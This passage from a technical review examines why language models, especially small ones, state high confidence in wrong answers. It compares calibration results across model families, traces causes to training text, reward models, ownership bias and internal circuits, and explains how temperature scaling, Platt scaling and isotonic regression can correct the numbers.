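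The seven models in the preregistered study had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, so the few answers below the ceiling were wrong somewhat more often than the others. Cacioli argues that this difference has little practical use because a system cannot act on a confidence score that is the same for almost every question.

Cacioli and Shen disagree about how far such results depend on the prompt. Shen concludes from two prompts and three models that overconfidence is "a property of the models, not of one prompt". Cacioli attributes the near-constant confidence to the combination of model, prompt and task, and leaves open whether a more elaborate prompt would do better. When Cacioli instead asked for one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", most of the models stopped answering the trivia questions properly and their accuracy fell below 5%. Karmakar and Chatterjee's results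 support a position in between, since a change of wording considerably narrowed one model's gap between confidence and accuracy but left all five models overconfident.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Shen and Cacioli tested models that researchers can download. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited an Apple model of about 3 billion parameters that people already have on their devices. They used the interface Apple offers outside developers and compared the model with three open models of similar size.

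On 2,900 factual questions, the Apple model's mean stated confidence was 98.8%, and its ECE was 0.701. The table also gives the share of all factual answers that were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more, the threshold Pandey and colleagues use for a confident answer.

| Model | ECE (points) | AUROC | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model | 70.1 | 0.47 | 67.9% |
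| Gemma 3 4B | 64.6 | 0.47 | 66.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 57.1 | 0.50 | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2 | 0.52 | 35.7% |

In a separate analysis in the same paper, the Apple model gave 3,019 short answers with at least 80% confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong, an accuracy of 28%. Nearly all of these errors also meet the 90% threshold used so far, because a mean stated confidence of 98.8% is possible only if at least 88% of the factual answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more.

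The errors were also hard to detect from the wording of the answers. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to separate right from wrong confident answers using 15 features that a user can see, such as length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. They write that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than those of the other three models, but their figure for Gemma is slightly lower (0.54).

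The Apple model confidently answered 69% of 110 questions that had a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. The figure was 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The Apple model can decline requests, since it refused to summarize 18% of a set of harmless texts, while the other models refused none.

The ECE of 70 points partly reflects the model's high error rate. When a model states 99% confidence in every answer, its ECE is almost the same as its error rate, and Pandey and colleagues call the figure partly mechanical for this reason. They also counted an answer as right only if its standardized text matched the reference answer, so some correct answers that were worded differently may count as errors. On a smaller set of 103 factual questions, the model was right 43% of the time and its ECE was 57 points. The AUROC is more informative because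 it does not depend on the error rate in this way. It is at or near chance for all four models, which suggests that the problem is common to models of this size and not specific to Apple's.

The ranking is less certain than the overall pattern. The Apple model ran on a laptop in its normal configuration, while the other three ran on a remote service. Changing how those three generate text moved their results by at most 3.5 points and left the Apple model last, but other differences between the two setups could still have affected the ranking. Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of the Apple model or operating system they used, so the figures may not hold for the models Apple announced in 2026.

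### Larger models from the same family

All the models so far are small. The fairest comparison is with a large model from the same family, because models from different companies differ in training as well as size. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, tested the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The models reasoned briefly before answering, and on multiple-choice questions they gave a probability for each option. The table gives the mean confidence in the chosen answer.

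| Questions | 8 billion: accuracy | 8 billion: confidence | 8 billion: gap | 70 billion: accuracy | 70 billion: confidence | 70 billion: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 91.1% | 94.5% | +3 | 95.4% | 94.7% | −1 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.8% | 85.5% | +2 | 91.9% | 85.8% | −6 |
| True or false | 69.3% | 86.0% | +17 | 78.6% | 90.6% | +12 |
| Logic puzzles | 33.7% | 88.8% | +55 | 38.4% | 89.5% | +51 |

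The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, but their mean confidence differed by less than one point on three of the four sets. On the fourth, the true-or-false questions, the larger model was more confident by about five points. Its overconfidence gap was smaller on all four sets, but only because it was right more often. Shen's explanation therefore also holds beyond 14 billion parameters, at least in this family.

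The gap between stated confidence and accuracy varied far more across question sets than between the two models. The small model was close to calibrated on science and reading questions, and the large one was overconfident by 51 points on the logic puzzles. The puzzles come from an old section of the American law school admission test, and only 86 remained after the researchers removed questions that at least one model had not answered properly. Accuracy on the puzzles has a margin of error of about ten points, well below the 51-point gap.

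The Gemma family shows a similar pattern for discrimination. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The AUROC was 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.505 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B, a small gain for a 27-fold increase in size. Gemma 4 31B, which is only slightly larger but a generation newer, reached 0.771.

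Most of this jump came from confident errors that disappeared, rather than from lower confidence in the errors that remained. Cacioli took the 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly with a confidence of 70% or more. Gemma 4 31B answered 83% of them correctly. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's, a difference that could be due to chance. It also made 32 new errors, at a mean confidence of 91%.

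ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested several tiers of the same closed model families on their 200 questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
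| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the larger model of each generation is better calibrated because it has the lower Brier score in every family they tested. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and ECE does not always agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower ECE than the larger Claude Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141), and Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.188 against 0.198). Part of the advantage that they attribute to calibration is simply accuracy.

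### Comparisons across families

Size explains even less when the models come from different families. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are both cheap models, yet Flash-Lite's ECE is four times as high. Nano also had a better Brier score than two much more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.5 (0.149) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213). Nano's result may look better than it should because its many missing answers counted as random guesses, whereas actual answers might have been confidently wrong.

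GPT-5 had the lowest ECE of the fifteen models tested, although its accuracy was six points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly and had an even lower ECE (0.053). This result comes from one person, so it only suggests what calibration is possible at moderate accuracy.

In Cacioli's atlas, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in the Claude family than in most others, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81. Among OpenAI's models, two open ones with about 20 and 120 billion parameters scored 0.79 and 0.80, so the larger was barely better. Both scored well above the closed GPT-5.4 (0.65), GPT-5.4 mini (0.65) and GPT-5.4 nano (0.58). The 120-billion model's score is based on only 518 of the 1,500 questions, because the program could not find a stated confidence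 in most of its other replies.

Some large models hedge more than their predecessors. Cacioli compared Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 on 80 questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. The newer model corrected 35% of them. On the rest, its mean confidence was 81%, down from 89% but still high for answers that were all wrong. A drop like this would help a user with a hard question, but there was none between the two Gemma models. The two Opus models are successive flagships, so comparing them doesn't show how size affects confidence.

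Pooling results from small and large models can make the small models' high stated confidence look more reliable than it is. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) tested twenty models, including cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4o Mini, on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. More than 90% of the answers in the most confident groups were right, and Godoy concludes that confidence is well calibrated and can guide human checking.

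This figure pools all twenty models, whose overall accuracy ranged from 60.5% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 94.6% for o3 Pro, so it depends on how many confident answers each model contributes. Suppose an accurate model gives 900 confident answers, of which 95% are right, and a weak one gives 300, of which 75% are right. Together they are right on 90%, but a student using the weak model would still find one in four of its confident answers wrong. The result is good evidence that high confidence can be justified when the models know the material, but it does not show that GPT-4.1 Nano was reliable at high confidence. The exams are also public and go back to 1981, so the models may have seen many of the questions in training, as Godoy acknowledges.

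### The effect of difficulty

In all these comparisons, overconfidence is greatest where accuracy is lowest. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, which they call the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The effect is difficult to study with ordinary test questions because a hard logic puzzle and an easy science question differ in more than difficulty.

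Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. They give a model a person's sex and current age and ask it to guess the person's age at death. The model then states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can compare the model's stated confidence with that probability instead of with one right or wrong answer.

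With a margin of 20 years, the eleven models stated 80.5% confidence on average, while the actual probability was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. The models lowered their confidence as the task became harder, but not by enough, so they went from underconfident to overconfident.

The researchers also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value of 0 means that a model lowers its confidence in step with the best achievable accuracy, and a value of 1 means that it does not lower it at all. The value was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B, so both barely lowered their confidence on harder questions. The larger model was more overconfident on the test as a whole, with a mean confidence of 72.0% and a score of 53.5%, compared with 59.9% and 48.4% for the smaller one.

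Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. The five in the study averaged 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six models. Memory may explain some of the difference, because three of the five often seemed to reproduce figures from the published life tables. However, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only one of 751 answers and still scored 0.18. Training a model to reason may therefore improve the accuracy of its stated confidence more than adding parameters would, but the study did not test the effect of training experimentally, and the reasoning models differed from the others in many ways.

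Difficulty also helps explain why small models look so much worse than large ones on the same test. A question that is easy for a 14-billion-parameter model may be hard for a 0.5-billion one, and if both answer with 90% confidence, the smaller one will be far more overconfident. On questions that are hard for all models, larger models should have less of an advantage. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differed by only four points on the logic puzzles, and GPT-4o, a large closed model, was overconfident by 50 points on them.

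A harder test for the best models is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by experts in dozens of subjects. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for it, calculates calibration error from the confidence the models state. The measure squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results as of March 2026:

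| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, with an ECE equivalent to 7 points. Its calibration error on the harder exam is 46 points. The two measures differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. The model does seem to hedge a little, because with an accuracy of 34.4% and an error of 46 points, its average confidence cannot have been above about 80%. That is lower than the near-constant 95% or more of many small models, but still more than twice its accuracy.

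Errors in the answer key may exaggerate these figures, because a model that confidently gives a correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is incorrect. The same article reports an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

Newer models answer more of the exam correctly. Artificial Analysis reports 55.5% accuracy for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Almost half of their answers are still wrong, and users would know which ones to doubt only if the models stated lower confidence in them.

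## Why models state high confidence in wrong answers

A model generates the "95" in "95% sure" the same way it generates the rest of its reply, and nothing in this process compares the number with how often the model is right on similar questions. The model produces high numbers because training made them likely in that position.

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with training on example conversations, usually followed by preference training, which makes the kinds of replies people prefer more likely.

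### Confidence learned from text

A base model can learn to state confidence only from text in which people state theirs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that the confidence scores that models state imitate the language of the training data and do not measure uncertainty.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) tests this idea by tracing confidence statements back to the training examples that influenced them most. Some of these examples concern the question and its answer, while others only contain similar statements of confidence. OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was often influenced by confidence statements whose wording was unrelated to the question. If the nurse's assistant works the same way, its "95% sure" may come more from unrelated confidence statements in its training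 data than from anything it learned about magnesium sulfate.

An experiment in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) also suggests that models do not link confident wording with correct content. Researchers inserted phrases of certainty or uncertainty into trivia questions, and models answered less accurately after the phrases of high certainty.

### What preference training rewards

In preference training, people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The language model then generates replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for high confidence, the language model will learn to state high confidence even when it is wrong.

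In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of a better and a worse reply and added a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the reply was bad. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than without scores.

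Reward model training data generally contain no confidence scores, so raters cannot have taught the models to prefer high scores by rewarding them directly. Raters may have favored replies that sounded sure, and the reward model may have extended that preference to numbers, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

Leng and colleagues also compared two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. Their confidence scores on commonsense questions were fairly spread out before the training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. This happened both when the training used a reward model and when it used a method that learns directly from ranked replies.

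Changing the reward gives stronger evidence that it is a cause of overconfidence. The researchers retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones, then used it to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both had lower ECE than under ordinary preference training, with similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics problems, Llama's ECE fell by 6.4 points. A control model trained to state its confidence under the original reward model was worse calibrated, so that training alone does not explain the improvement.

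In a simpler variant, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores:

Adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence as a fraction. If the model states 90% confidence, a reply one point above average gains 0.8 and a reply one point below average loses 0.8. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the reply is better than usual. This variant also lowered ECE, although a reply that gets a high reward is not necessarily correct.

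### Probability concentrated on one answer

Preference training can also distort token probabilities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A model that gives A 60% of the time earns less reward than one that always gives A, so training pushes the model toward always giving A even though the raters are divided. Xiao and colleagues (2025) call this loss of alternatives "preference collapse" (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*).

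Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from each model's confidence in all four options of every question, so their ECEs are not comparable with those calculated from only the chosen answer.

| Model | Token probability: base | Token probability: post-trained | Stated percentage: base | Stated percentage: post-trained |
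|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

The base models' token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) in every case. Most of the increase came from the training itself, and the chat format added a little more.

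Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models, so preference training cannot be the only cause. Calibration then got worse in all six models after post-training. A model that stated 95% confidence in each of the four options would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.70, because only a quarter of the options are right. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B had a slightly higher error.

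### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then had the model state its confidence that the answer was right.

The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. When they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. A third measure, the token probability of "true" when the model judges the answer, differed by 16 points. The researchers call this difference ownership bias. It also appeared on mathematics problems and questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, a closed model, stated percentages 11 points higher for its own answers.

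Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidences in them would add up to 100%. For answers presented as the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. For answers presented as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%.

The result is surprising because chat models tend to agree with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. However, they inserted every option in turn, so most of the answers attributed to the model were not ones it would have chosen. Presenting an answer as the model's own was enough to raise confidence. The wording may have contributed as well as the answer's position in the conversation, because one prompt asked about "your answer"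 and the other about "the answer".

Models were better calibrated when an answer was presented as the user's, but this does not mean that they judged it more accurately. Three of every four answers in the main test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence on all answers would have reduced expected calibration error (ECE). When the researchers plotted confidence for right and wrong answers, they generally found no clear separation between the two.

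### A circuit that raises the number

A language model computes its output in layers, each made up of many components that pass numbers to later layers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise stated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered a factual question, then stated their confidence from 0 to 99.

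The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured how this changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its confidence. In some cases the preference fell sharply. They used these cases to trace the circuit, or set of connections between components, that had kept the preference high.

Fewer than 0.6% of all connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

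A control experiment on Qwen suggests that the circuit responds to whether an answer is the one the model gave, rather than whether it is correct. Confidence was high for the model's original answer and fell when the researchers replaced it. On their scale, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 for the correct answer, 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. All these answers were in the model's own turn of the conversation, so this effect adds to the ownership bias.

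The researchers then weakened the circuit by adjusting its ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. The table shows the ECE before the adjustment and at the best adjustment strength they tried. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions without answer options.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 |
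| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.109 |

These large reductions show that the circuit helps cause the high numbers, but not that the model could judge each answer well without it. Qwen2.5 3B answered about a fifth of the NQOpen questions correctly. Stating 20% confidence on all of them would give a Brier score of about 0.16, and the adjusted model's best score was 0.159. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering the average confidence, not from telling right answers from wrong ones. A standard statistical correction of the printed numbers also achieved a lower ECE in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report.

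### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

To judge its confidence better, a model would need information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where moving in a particular direction may correspond to a change in meaning.

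Researchers had each model answer the same questions 50 times and calculated how often it answered each one correctly. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts this success rate from the model's activations before it starts to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual success rate at 0.80. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy even when nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

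A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Miao and Ungar compared the directions the two probes used by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in such a large space would be too, so this result is limited evidence on its own. But they also compared groups of ten directions for each property and found them about as far apart as random groups. The information that predicts accuracy seems to have little to do with the confidence the model states.

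Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation in Qwen2.5 3B. Of the ten components most important for stated confidence, only about three were also among the ten most important for retrieving the answer.

Moving the activations along the confidence direction changed the confidence that the models stated. On mathematics problems, Mistral's mean stated confidence was 65% without intervention, 23% at the strongest downward setting and 99% at the strongest upward one. A direction taken from a base model also worked on its post-trained version. The direction from the base Llama lowered the post-trained Llama's mean stated confidence from 88% to 11%.

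The researchers used the probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem, then steered its stated confidence toward that estimate. On the mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Unlike a general reduction in confidence, this method can lower stated confidence on one question and raise it on another.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed to state accurate confidence but fail to report it. Their results support this for the problems they tested, but the correct confidence number comes from the probe, which a developer must train on questions with known answers. Steering only makes the model print that number. People using an ordinary chat app can't use the probe or steering.

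### What reasoning changes

A model may be able to bring out some of this information by working through a problem before stating its confidence. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is too large to count as small. They gave it 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before answering, adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped too early.

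Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On questions that only required recalling a fact, about 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy by only two points, so the higher AUROC on those questions cannot be due mainly to better answers.

The researchers argue that a reasoning model considers alternatives and then summarizes how much they disagreed. A separate model that read only the reasoning predicted correctness about as well as the original model's stated confidence did. Their further conclusion, that the model has no hidden confidence signal, is too strong. The activations could contain information that the stated number doesn't reflect, and Miao and Ungar found such information in smaller models. Even with reasoning, the model remained overconfident,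 averaging about 80% confidence in its wrong answers.

Miao and Ungar report that a model's confidence ratings get worse when it is asked to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. The directions for accuracy and confidence then opposed each other at some layers, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning and call it "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, so the reasoning could not have influenced the number. The result concerns being asked to do both tasks at once and does not contradict the benefit of reasoning first.

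Training a model to reason has mixed effects. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary 14-billion-parameter chat model with two reasoning models of the same size. One had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other was then trained further with rewards for solving problems. The last column counts replies in which the model did not attempt an answer on two sets of factual questions, one of them SimpleQA.

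| Model | Competition math: accuracy | Competition math: ECE | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model (Qwen2.5) | 11.3% | 0.760 | 6.0% | 0.625 | 1,136 |
| Learned from solutions (R1-Distill) | 46.7% | 0.342 | 5.7% | 0.719 | 102 |
| Further trained with rewards (DeepCoder) | 57.7% | 0.222 | 5.3% | 0.705 | 103 |

Reasoning training improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics. On factual questions, the reasoning models almost stopped saying "I don't know" but were no more accurate. When they answered questions that the chat model had declined, they were right less than 3% of the time. A student who asks a small reasoning model for an obscure date may therefore get a confident guess where a chat model would have declined to answer.

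Zeng and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models have become less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But these reasoning models started from base models, so they may never have learned to decline questions as the chat model did. Unattempted questions also fell in larger models, from 2,492 to 76 at 32 billion parameters and from 480 to 81 between a much larger DeepSeek chat model and its reasoning counterpart. Unlike the small reasoning models, the larger DeepSeek reasoning model also answered more questions correctly and was better calibrated than its chat counterpart.

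*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models are generally overconfident on harder question sets, typically stating confidence above 85%. One of the models in Cacioli's preregistered study was trained on a reasoning model's solutions, and its stated confidence was as uninformative as the other models'.

### Which causes are specific to small models

These causes also apply to larger models, which learn from human text and preference training and show ownership bias. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the bias in stated percentages averaged 13 points for the smaller model of each family and 23 for the larger.

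Small models might be more overconfident than large ones because both tend to state high confidence, but small models get fewer answers right. If so, small and large models should state similar confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy should shrink as accuracy rises. Several model families, including Llama 3.1, show this pattern.

Alternatively, small models might have a weaker internal signal of error. If so, probes and token probabilities should also be less informative in small models, and there should be less signal for training to use. Poor stated confidence could result from a missing signal or from failure to use an existing one, so it is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

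Some evidence suggests that smaller models have a weaker signal of whether their answers are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that larger models had better-calibrated token probabilities in almost all cases. In *EpiCaR* (2026), researchers trained models to evaluate their own answers and found that a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters could produce too few correct solutions to learn from. They suggest that a model may need a minimum level of ability before such training works.

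Above that size, the signal seems to be present. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with probes on trivia questions. OLMo 3 7B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.272, hardly better than the 0.275 for random numbers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.246, and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 0.120. The probes scored 0.110, 0.116 and 0.103 for the same three models, so the models differed far more in what they stated than in what a probe could detect. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different companies and the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

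Cacioli also showed that a small model can learn to state confidence that helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. He trained Gemma 3 4B to base its confidence on how well its repeated answers to the same question agreed. The first attempt lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 because nearly all the training examples had high confidence. After he included low-confidence examples, AUROC reached 0.774 on new trivia questions, so the model must have had some internal signal of error.

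Post-training may also worsen the calibration of token probabilities more in small models than in large ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that these probabilities were about equally well calibrated in the smaller and larger base models they tested. Post-training then raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities about twice as much in the smaller models as in the larger ones in the Llama and Qwen families, and two and a half times as much in Gemma. The ECE of stated confidence, however, rose more in the larger Llama and Qwen models. Users see only stated confidence, so the greater increase in token-probability ECE does not explain why small models look worse to them.

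The better-supported explanation for overconfidence in models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters is that they know less than larger models but share their habit of stating high confidence. Near 1 billion parameters, a weaker internal signal of whether an answer is right probably adds to the problem. A stricter test would compare models of different sizes from one family on questions that are equally hard for each model. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this kind of matching to study why small reasoning models fail, and keeps only problems that a given model solves in 25% to 75% of its attempts. If probes separated right from wrong answers equally well at every size on such questions, a weaker signal could not explain the difference in overconfidence.

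## Correcting stated confidence and deciding when to defer

A developer who builds an app on a small model can correct the model's stated confidence before anyone sees it, even if she can't stop the model from stating high confidence. If the model is right on only 65% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence, the app can show "65%" instead. Researchers call this recalibration. To do it, the developer tests the model on questions with known answers and measures how often it is right at each stated confidence. She can also use the corrected number to decide which questions to defer to a person or a stronger model.

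### Three ways to recalibrate

Two of the standard methods work with log-odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, and anything lower has negative log-odds. These formulas convert a confidence c into log-odds and log-odds z back into a confidence:

logit(c) = ln[c / (1 − c)]

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number T, the temperature:

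Corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%. At T = 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%, and at T = 10 it becomes 57%.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

Corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The slope a scales the log-odds, as 1/T does, and b shifts them all by the same amount. With a = 0.5 and b = −2, a stated 95% becomes 37%.

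Isotonic regression starts with the model's accuracy at each stated confidence and merges neighboring values wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 80% confidence but only 60 of 100 at 85%. Isotonic regression gives all 200 answers a corrected confidence of 65%. Because the method has no fixed formula, it can follow any rising pattern, but with few labeled questions it also follows chance variation.

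All three methods can almost completely correct the small model in the earlier worked example, which had an ECE of 0.29.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Temperature scaling (T = 4.76) | Platt scaling (a = 0.33, b = −0.33) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 85% | 60% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| 95% | 65% | 65% | 66% | 65% |

After correction, the ECE is about 0.01 or less in each case. However, the corrections were fitted to the same answers used to evaluate them, so a fair test needs new questions.

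### Why the ranking stays the same

Shen proves that a strictly increasing correction cannot improve discrimination. A correction is strictly increasing if a higher stated confidence always becomes a higher corrected confidence. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope is positive, as it was for all 22 combinations of model and question set that Shen tested.

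If one answer has a higher stated confidence than another, it also has a higher corrected confidence, and tied answers stay tied. AUROC depends only on such comparisons between right and wrong answers, so it cannot change. In the worked example, it is 0.53 before and after either correction.

Temperature scaling turned 85% into 59% and 95% into 65%, so a threshold of 62% after the correction selects exactly the answers that a threshold of 90% selected before it. Any group of answers that a threshold can select from the corrected numbers was already available from the original ones. The correction therefore gives the operator a threshold she can interpret, but it cannot lower the error rate for the same number of answers.

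Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing because it merges different confidence values into one. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. The operator then has fewer thresholds to choose from. Merging can raise AUROC slightly when it turns wrongly ordered answers into ties, but it cannot separate answers that had the same stated confidence. Separating them requires more information, such as token probability or the subject of the question.

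### Why temperature scaling cannot go below 50%

Shen's second result concerns models that always state more than 50% confidence but are right less than half the time. If c is above 50%, its log-odds are positive. Dividing a positive number by a positive temperature gives another positive number, so the corrected confidence is still above 50%. The mean corrected confidence must then also be above 50%, and the overconfidence gap must be larger than 50% minus the model's accuracy. Since ECE is never smaller than the gap:

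ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

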